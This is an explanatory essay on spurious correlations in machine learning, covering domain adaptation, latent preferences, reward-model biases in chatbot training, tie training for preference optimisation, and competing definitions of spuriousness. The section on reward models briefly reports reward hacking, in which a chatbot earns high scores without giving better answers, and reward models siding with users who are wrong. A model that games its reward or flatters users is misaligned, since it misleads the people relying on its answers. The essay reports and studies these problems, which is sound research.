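A remedy's success is weak evidence for the label used to justify it. All three camps could claim last-layer retraining. It uses a penalty and held-out data, as the overfitting camp recommends. It needs a record of the background, which the missing-variable camp would ask for. And balancing the groups makes the background independent of the bird, as an experimenter would by assigning backgrounds at random. Failures are also hard to interpret. IRM failed on Colored MNIST partly because of the settings chosen, and causal selection may have failed because the selected features were incomplete.

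A more informative comparison keeps the method fixed and varies the information used to tune it. On Colored MNIST, IRM's accuracy rose from 51.8 to 70.2 per cent when its settings could be chosen using data from the test environment. The same information added only 6.5 points with ordinary training. Invariance training therefore helped, but only with information from outside the training environments.

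Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, analyse how far a few labelled cases from the new setting can supply such information. They accept that ordinary training often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. One reason they give is that the training environments usually do not determine which features are invariant. Another is that the invariant features may predict poorly in the new setting.

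Their solution is to list candidate models using causal knowledge, fit each one to the plentiful old data, and choose between them using the new cases. In their example, a doctor wants to predict skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. One symptom looks different there, and the doctor doesn't know whether a second one does. One candidate therefore uses only the causes of the disease, and another adds the second symptom. If that symptom looks the same in the new population, the model that includes it will predict better.

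Kostin and colleagues prove that, for linear models, choosing from a list of candidates fitted to old data can greatly reduce the number of new cases needed. With 20 features, coming within 0.01 of the lowest achievable error takes on the order of 20/0.01 = 2,000 new cases when learning from those alone. Choosing from a list can reduce the number to the order of 20. That requires a list that contains a good model, enough old data to fit it, and candidates whose errors in the new setting differ enough to tell them apart.

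Causal knowledge helps most when the new setting is very different from the old one, because large shifts tend to produce large differences between candidates. If two candidates differ in error by 0.01, the procedure that Kostin and colleagues propose needs on the order of 100 new cases to choose between them, while simple cross-validation may need 10,000. With far fewer than 100 cases, no procedure can reliably match the better candidate, but picking the wrong one adds only 0.01 to the error.

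## When the target is a preference nobody observes

Using a few new cases to choose between candidate models works only if those cases come with the right answers. Steinhardt's post appeared on LessWrong in a series on value learning, the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from their behaviour. The data in that setting never include the right answer. A shop records what its customers buy, and a car can record how an expert drives, but neither records the preference behind the behaviour. That preference is a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model contains but nobody observes.

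Economists estimate unobserved preferences with discrete choice models. In these models, facts about the buyer and the goods (x) influence a utility (z), which measures how much the buyer would like each good, and the utility determines the choice (y). An analyst fits the model to predict y from x as well as possible, then reads off the implied values of z. A held-out test only compares predicted choices with recorded ones, so a model can pass it even if its estimates of z are wrong.

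### A drink on a good shelf

Suppose a buyer picks a certain drink with probability

logistic(preference + shelf effect),

where logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The shelf effect applies only when the drink stands at eye level, and in the shop's records it always does.

| Preference | Shelf effect | Probability on the good shelf | Probability on another shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
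| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The records determine only the sum of the two numbers, so the three rows are observationally equivalent, like the shops that sell drinks and sunglasses. A million visits would give the sum with a typical error of about 0.003, but neither a held-out test nor a penalty on the parameters could show how the sum divides between the two numbers. Moving the drink for a hundred visits would be far more useful, because the first row predicts about 88 purchases and the second about 73, with a typical error of three or four.

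Steinhardt blames mis-specification for errors about latent variables. He warns that calling z "the utility function" does not make it one, and the shelf example supports him. A model with no shelf effect would fit these records perfectly with a "preference" of 2, even if half of that number were due to the shelf. But he also says that a well-specified model will recover the right distribution of z, given enough data. That holds only if the model is also *identifiable*, meaning that different parameter values predict different data. In the shelf example, the model family contains the true process, but the data still don't determine the preference.

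Mis-specification is a better diagnosis if the drink is on each shelf for half of the visits and the model ignores shelves. If the true preference and shelf effect are both 1, the fitted preference settles at 1.42. That value matches the overall purchase rate of 81 per cent but gives the wrong rate for each shelf, and more visits won't correct the error.

Narang's diagnosis, that the data are too few or not rich enough, describes the original shelf example well, because the shelf never varies across a million visits. Narang added that plentiful data can be too poor only when the model is mis-specified. The example shows that plentiful data can be too poor even when the model is correct, so the case for blaming the data is stronger than Narang claimed.

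Dearnaley's capable learner revises its model until it fits, so here it would keep its first model, which already fits. A learner that weighted every row by its probability would represent its uncertainty about the split, but a million visits would not reduce that uncertainty. Dearnaley's comment also contains a better answer, because he described value learning as a full research project in anthropology, which would need an AI capable of scientific work. A researcher who noticed that the records could not separate the two numbers would move the drink or ask the buyer.

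Steinhardt proposes judging a model by how well it predicts across many counterfactual situations, which leads to the same experiment. Under that standard, any part of a utility function that could affect some action has to match reality. But suppose the drink moves to a low shelf and purchases fall to 73 per cent. The display may have been swaying the buyer, or the buyer may sincerely dislike bending down. Both explanations predict the same purchases on every shelf, but the difference matters to someone arranging the shop for the buyer's benefit. Separating them would take a different experiment, such as having an assistant fetch the drink. The commenter Chantiel doubted that anyone could write a well-specified model of a person, since perfect predictions might require modelling every neuron.

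### Reward models and their shelves

Developers who train chatbots on human judgements observe people's choices but not the preferences behind them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns from these comparisons to give each response a score. The developers then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers the first response is logistic(first score − second score). The score is a latent variable inferred from people's choices, so it can reflect the influence of length, formatting or flattery on those choices.

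*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's.

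The training data explain part of this. When only one of two training responses used jargon, people chose that response 54.4 per cent of the time. The imbalance is slight, yet on the jargon pairs the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. But a preference for a surface feature is not always an error. The reward models strongly favoured lists, and so did the human judges.

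Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing response had been rewritten to show one of the features. Disagreement fell to 32.5 per cent on average, and fell most for vagueness and jargon. For flattery it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent. They attribute this rise to overcorrection, since the models' scores had already favoured flattery less than people's choices did. The method seems prone to overcorrection because a model trained on extra pairs where a feature appears only in the losing response learns to penalise the feature rather than ignore it.

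Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that some of the best available reward models overcorrect for a preference for long answers. They paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with short and long versions of the right answers. An older model favoured the long versions. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the right one was long.

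Fein and colleagues also tested what happens when a user suggests a wrong answer to a question the reward model would otherwise get right. The five models sided with the user in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing one direction from a model's internal activity could reduce the length bias, but the same technique could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Agreement is partly a legitimate signal, since users are often right.

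Held-out benchmarks may not expose these errors. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for misleading cues and applies it to RewardBench2, a standard test for reward models. In one of the benchmark's six parts, nine of the ten strongest cues were features such as length and formatting rather than particular words. A reward model that favors such cues could score higher as a result.

Averaging several reward models should cancel the errors peculiar to each. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), earlier work found that averaging reduces *reward hacking*, in which a chatbot earns high scores without giving better answers, but does not eliminate it, because the models often share systematic errors. This result would be expected if accidents of training explain only part of the problem.

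### Unlimited comparisons and tied pairs

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, ask whether unlimited comparisons would solve the problem. They study *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. To make the mathematics tractable, they replace the logistic loss with a quadratic approximation. The weights w that the score gives to each feature then satisfy

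Σw = 2μ.

Here μ contains the average differences between the preferred and rejected responses, and Σ contains the average products of those differences. The approximation pushes the margin between the two responses toward 2 in every pair, however much better the preferred response is.

Suppose the better response always wins, and is better by one point of quality in half the pairs and by three points in the other half. Whatever the difference in quality, it is also one unit longer in 90 per cent of pairs and one unit shorter in the rest. Solving the equation gives a weight of 0.59 per point of quality and 0.66 per unit of length, so a response that is one point better but one unit shorter scores lower than the worse one. More pairs of the same kind would not change this. If the score used quality alone, the winner's lead in score would be three times as large in some pairs as in others.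 Including length makes the leads more even, because it usually adds the same amount to each.

Their remedy is to add *ties*, which are pairs of equally good responses with a randomly chosen winner. Any difference in score within a tie must come from something other than quality. If a quarter of all pairs are ties that differ by one unit in length, the weights become 0.68 for quality and 0.39 for length, and the better response always gets the higher score.

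The theorem is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the approximation is accurate only for leads well below 1. If people's choices followed the logistic rule and depended only on quality, a model fitted exactly to unlimited data would give length no weight. The failure in the example is therefore more like a wrong model form than a lack of data, even though better data fix it.

Experiments without the approximation support the same conclusion, however. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the same research, reports that a neural network was right about 25 per cent of the time when the misleading correlations reversed. Its accuracy stayed at that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70 per cent at 32,000 pairs.

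In another experiment, a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, chose between two hotels. Price, star rating, amenities and distance determined which was better. Irrelevant details such as the street number correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Correlation unchanged | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
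|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences only | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92 | 83 | 87 |

The two sets of ties were the same size, so extra data cannot explain the difference between them. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of ties matters because a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. Selecting the ties where the scores differ most reduced misplaced reliance about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

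With ties, nobody needs to list the misleading features, but somebody needs to know that two responses are equally good. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that judges often know only which response looks good. The reply conceded that if the best available judgement is a careful look, ties can reduce the weight on features that impress a careless judge but cannot correct the careful judge's mistakes. True quality is still unobserved, like the buyer's preference.

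*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) adds that users' objectives can confound the comparisons. For example, if people who want short answers mostly ask about programming, the data may not show whether the preference for brevity comes from the topic or the person. The paper recommends targeted interventions when collecting preference data.

### Penalising one cue can strengthen another

Developers can also penalise a misleading feature directly. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised response length while training a small chatbot against a reward model. As they raised the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the chatbot's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Confidence probably rose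 partly because hedging takes extra words, which the penalty discourages, and because reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or moves the bias to another feature. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response in the set. Training changes what the chatbot writes, so its new responses may not resemble the fixed set. They surveyed 30 published studies of such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to certify success. They recommend testing the responses that the trained chatbot writes and measuring several features besides the targeted one. The proof doesn't show how common such failures are, and the experiment used only one chatbot and one reward model.

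### Can a learner get causes from text?

Some argue more generally that a system trained only on fixed records will confuse causes once it starts to act. Doctors usually write a confident diagnosis after seeing test results that support it, so a model trained on their notes learns that a confident diagnosis is good evidence of such results. If the model writes the diagnosis itself without any results, then continues the note as if the results existed, it has treated its own action as an observation.

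Adding records from more hospitals may not help if the notes leave out what the doctors saw. The model would learn the average relation between the diagnosis and the missing information, which may not hold at another hospital. Some researchers therefore doubt the *scaling hypothesis*, the view that training larger models on more data with the same simple method can produce general competence.

The main reply is that people also learn much of what they know about causes from text. Few have tested for themselves whether smoking causes cancer. Someone who reads about a randomised trial learns the result of an intervention without carrying it out, so text contains far more causal information than a list of purchases. This also limits what follows from Richens and Everitt's theorem, since textbooks may describe a causal model that sales records cannot determine.

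Defenders of the argument answer that children experiment constantly, and that general causal knowledge may not reveal which hidden cause is at work in a particular case. Both sides seem to have a point about the shelf. A model trained on text about marketing would have learned that eye-level displays tend to raise sales, so it would assign a low probability to the shelf having no effect. But the purchase records still wouldn't be enough to determine how much the display sways this buyer.

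The hotel experiment suggests that a model can have causal knowledge and not use it. Llama's pretraining text presumably contained enough information to show that a street number does not make a hotel better, yet the model's accuracy fell by 28 points when the correlation reversed. It still did better than chance, while a model that relied only on the irrelevant details would have been wrong almost every time. The experiment cannot show how much of this result came from pretraining, and much larger models may behave differently.

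The length-penalty experiment gives sceptics of scaling less support. Lamparth and colleagues also trained the chatbot for 600 steps without the penalty, using the same reward model, which had learned from comparisons collected in advance. The chatbot's trivia accuracy and expressed confidence did not change, and the damage appeared only with the penalty.

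## Whether the right label depends on what the model is for

Human judges and reward models both favoured responses with lists. List formatting may or may not be a misleading feature, depending on what developers want the score for. Counting lists helps predict which response people will choose, but it is a poor measure of whether the content is correct. Some researchers conclude that a correlation can be spurious only relative to a purpose. If so, there may be no single correct label, and people who say "overfitting", "missing variable" or "no causal understanding" may just want different things from their models.

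### Four standards

The best evidence for this view is Samuel Bell and Skyler Wang's 2026 survey of how machine-learning researchers use the word "spurious", *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (*Big Data & Society*). They searched a database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 freely available papers with at least one citation. They screened a random 200, kept 49 and added 16 well-known papers from the bibliographies. Both read all 65, separately noted why each paper treated a correlation as spurious, and then compared notes. In the other 513 papers, they found 222 more relevant ones but no new type of reason.

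In statistics, a spurious correlation is usually a non-causal one, but only 12 of the 287 papers (4 per cent) used a causal definition. Bell and Wang sorted the other reasons for calling a correlation spurious into four standards, and one paper could appeal to several.

| Standard | The model should only use correlations that... | Papers | What researchers still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
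| Generalisability | hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) | Which data, for example from another city or another continent |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) | What the task includes |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) | Which harms count |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) | Which people, and whether the model should outperform them |

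These counts depend on how two readers interpreted sentences that were often vague. The search terms would also miss papers that discuss the same failures only as "confounding" or "invariance", so researchers may think about causes more often than the 4 per cent figure suggests.

The metal marker on the chest X-rays arguably fails all four standards, so researchers can agree to reject it without agreeing why. In other cases the standards conflict. Posts that mention minority groups are more often abusive because those groups are the targets of much online abuse. The correlation holds on new data, but a filter that relies on it will also flag harmless posts in which people call themselves gay or lesbian. What is relevant in an image can also depend on the task. One ImageNet photograph labeled "tench", a kind of fish, shows a person posing with their catch. The person is irrelevant if the task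 is to name the fish, but a description of the picture would have to include them.

### Moonlight and tides

Bell and Wang also give an example of a correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense but useful. The moon's phase affects both how bright the night is and the tidal range, which is the difference between high and low water. Brightening the night with floodlights would not change the tidal range, but the link is stable, so someone could predict the tidal range from the moonlight reasonably well.

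A simplified harbour shows which parts of this depend on purpose. Tides are largest at new and full moon and smallest at half moon. Let L be the share of the moon's face that is lit, and suppose that the tidal range in metres is

2 + 4(2L − 1)².

This gives 6 metres at new and full moon and 2 metres at half moon. Someone who fits a straight line to a full lunar month will get a flat line that predicts 4 metres every day. They may conclude that moonlight contains no information about the tides. A model with an L² term would predict the tides exactly, so the straight line has the wrong form whatever its purpose.

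The model's purpose determines whether relying on moonlight is a mistake. A harbour master with clear skies and a light meter can safely use moonlight to predict the tides. If the town installs floodlights, the meter's readings will rise and the forecasts will fail. Someone who hopes to lower the tides by switching the floodlights off has misunderstood the correlation. But in all three cases the correlation comes from the moon, and recording the moon's phase would repair the forecasts.

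How long a correlation has to last also depends on the purpose. Moneda (2021), in *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality*, describes working out which Brazilian football club a news article is about. A player's name is a good clue until the player changes clubs. The correlation is not accidental, but it is temporary, so it would be useful for sorting this month's news and misleading for sorting ten years of it.

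### Two definitions applied to restaurant reviews

Researchers have also tried to define spuriousness without mentioning a model's purpose. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares two such definitions for language data. The *informativeness* definition, taken from Matt Gardner and colleagues, counts a word as spuriously correlated with a label if the word alone gives any information about the label. Its rationale is that context can reverse the meaning of any word, so a model that relies on single words has not understood the text. The *causal* definition counts the correlation as spurious only if changing the word would leave the correct label the same.

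Eisenstein tests them on imaginary reviews, each with a dish, a verb and an adjective, such as "the pizza was delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. Half of the reviews are about pizza and half are about sushi, and 90 per cent of the pizza reviews are positive while 90 per cent of the sushi reviews are negative. The verb is negated in one in ten of both the positive and the negative reviews, as in "the sushi wasn't disappointing".

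| Word and its replacement | Reviews with the word that are positive | Does the replacement reverse the sentiment? | Spurious by informativeness? | Spurious by the causal definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza", replaced by "sushi" | 90% | No | Yes | Yes |
| "delicious", replaced by "disappointing" | 90% | Yes | Yes | No |
| "wasn't", replaced by "was" | 50% | Yes | No | No |

The definitions disagree about "delicious". It predicts the sentiment exactly as well as "pizza" does, so these percentages can't distinguish the two words. Telling them apart requires knowing that the choice of dish doesn't make a review positive. "Wasn't" shows that a word can reverse the sentiment without giving any information by itself. If half of all reviews had negated verbs, "delicious" would give no information by itself either.

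A model that classifies reviews only by the dish would fall from 90 to 10 per cent accuracy in a town where people prefer sushi as strongly as they prefer pizza here. A model that uses only the adjective would keep its 90 per cent there, but would fall to 50 per cent among reviewers who negate half of their verbs. A model can therefore rely on a causal correlation and still predict badly because it has the wrong form. The adjective model treats the effect of the adjective as fixed, when it depends on the verb.

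Eisenstein defends the causal definition by arguing that non-causal correlations are less likely to last. For example, tastes in food vary more between groups of reviewers than the meaning of "amazing" does. This argument is plausible, but he also argues that frequencies change more easily than the meanings of words. The frequency of negation should then change easily too, and the model that uses only the adjective depends on that frequency.

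Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge. More recent papers still differ on the definition. *UNMASK* uses informativeness to find candidates, then tests whether the model relies on them. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of the memories that AI agents keep of past tasks, calls an association spurious if it reflects no real causal relationship. *Probing the Probes* (2025), on detecting concepts inside neural networks, calls a feature spurious if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. "Delicious" would be spurious by that last definition, since "wasn't disappointing" also makes a review positive.

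### Predicting and explaining

Statisticians often divide purposes into prediction and explanation. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as using them to predict new observations. In one of its examples, researchers studied 461 coin auctions on eBay to find out what determines the final price. They left out the number of bidders because it is a result of the bidders' choices. Someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction should include the number of bidders so far, but this isn't possible for a forecast made before the auction opens, because nobody knows the number yet.

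A model's purpose can also change which data to collect. Shmueli cites work on grouped data, such as pupils in schools. Adding pupils to each school often helps more with predicting a new pupil's result in one of those schools, while adding schools helps more with estimating the general relation. By the same reasoning, a hospital that wants a model only for its own use may be right to collect more of its own images.

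Shmueli also shows that a model known to be wrong can predict better than the true one. Suppose that drink sales equal temperature plus 0.2 times humidity plus noise of variance 1, and that temperature and humidity each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Leaving out humidity causes some error, but so does estimating its coefficient from few records. With n days of records, her condition for the simpler model to predict better is

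1 > n × 0.2² × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.0144n,

which holds for up to 69 days. The simpler model's coefficient on temperature is too high, at about 1.16 on average instead of 1, because temperature stands in for some of the humidity.

The two purposes conflict less here than they seem to. With 50 days of records, the simpler model's temperature coefficient has a typical error of about 0.21, compared with 0.24 for the true model, whose estimate is right on average but noisier. The simpler model is therefore slightly better even for estimating the effect of temperature, but its success does not show that humidity has no effect. With 1,000 days, the true model is better for both purposes.

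More data does not resolve the conflict for the shops that sell drinks and sunglasses, because their records cannot show what selling more sunglasses would do. The contrast between prediction and explanation therefore covers two problems, too little data and a lack of causal information, and more records solve only the first.

### Reading a predictive model as an explanation

*The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) describes what happens when researchers ignore the difference between prediction and explanation. Regularisation deliberately biases a model to prevent overfitting. The lasso, for example, sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and it tends to do so even when many small influences exist. A zero coefficient is therefore poor evidence that the variable has no influence.

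Correlated variables make this worse. If a shop has two thermometers side by side, the lasso may keep one and drop the other, and a few different days in the records could reverse the choice while hardly changing the forecasts. But someone who read the coefficients as an explanation would think only one thermometer mattered, and someone who compared two such models might think neither did. Statisticians call it the *Rashomon effect* when many models predict about equally well but suggest different explanations.

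Del Giudice finds both mistakes in research on sex differences in the brain. One team trained a model that identified a person's sex from the shape of the cortex with 97 per cent accuracy, then used the model's weights to state where male and female brains mainly differ. Their method assumed that only a few features matter, so it was bound to favour a map with few regions. A later review noted that such models rely on different regions in different studies, and took this as evidence against a fixed set of core differences. Del Giudice replies that the models would be expected to rely on different regions even if the differences were perfectly stable. He argues only that these models support neither conclusion, not that either conclusion is false.

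Deliberate bias can sometimes make a model better as an explanation. Del Giudice accepts that it can help if it matches the real structure of the problem, and in Janzing's simulations a stronger penalty often brought the coefficients closer to the true effects. Fitting several models and comparing them also helps. But a variable may predict well only because it was measured more accurately than the real cause, and Del Giudice thinks only explicit causal reasoning can correct errors like this.

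### What purpose leaves open

Whether relying on a correlation is a fault depends on what the model is for, but the source of the correlation does not. Margarine consumption and divorces, for example, matched by chance, so relying on that match is a fault for every use except describing the old records. Fresh data, an experiment or a different type of curve can help to distinguish between chance, a common cause and a curve of the wrong form, and the results do not depend on the model's purpose.

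The right repair depends on the source of the problem as well as the model's purpose. In the fourth shop, the shopkeeper's purpose determines whether the best penalty is 0 or 2, but the value of 2 depends on the strength of the confounding, which can't be inferred from the purpose.

People who think the label depends on purpose can answer that the diagnosis also depends on it. Whether a failure counts as a sampling gap or a shift gap depends on D, which people choose according to where they want to use the model. No correlation holds in every possible distribution, so "fails to generalise" means little until someone says which settings matter. Kostin and colleagues point out that aiming for robustness in the worst possible setting may worsen the performance of a model that only has to work in one known setting.

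This is a good argument about which label to use, but it doesn't apply to how to fix the model. Another million images from the same laboratory would not stop the biopsy classifier from relying on the lamp, however people define D.

A model's purpose matters most when the data contain no error to fix. Most nurses are women, so an image generator asked for a nurse may return mostly women. Bell and Wang observe that whether it should depends on whether people want pictures of the world as it is or as it could be. A larger sample, an extra variable or an experiment would not settle that. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) also leaves such decisions to people. Its method finds the main directions in which further training has changed a model's weights, and someone who knows the subject then judges whether they represent a correlation worth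 removing. All three labels imply that the model has misrepresented something about the world, but people may object to the nurse images even if they are accurate.
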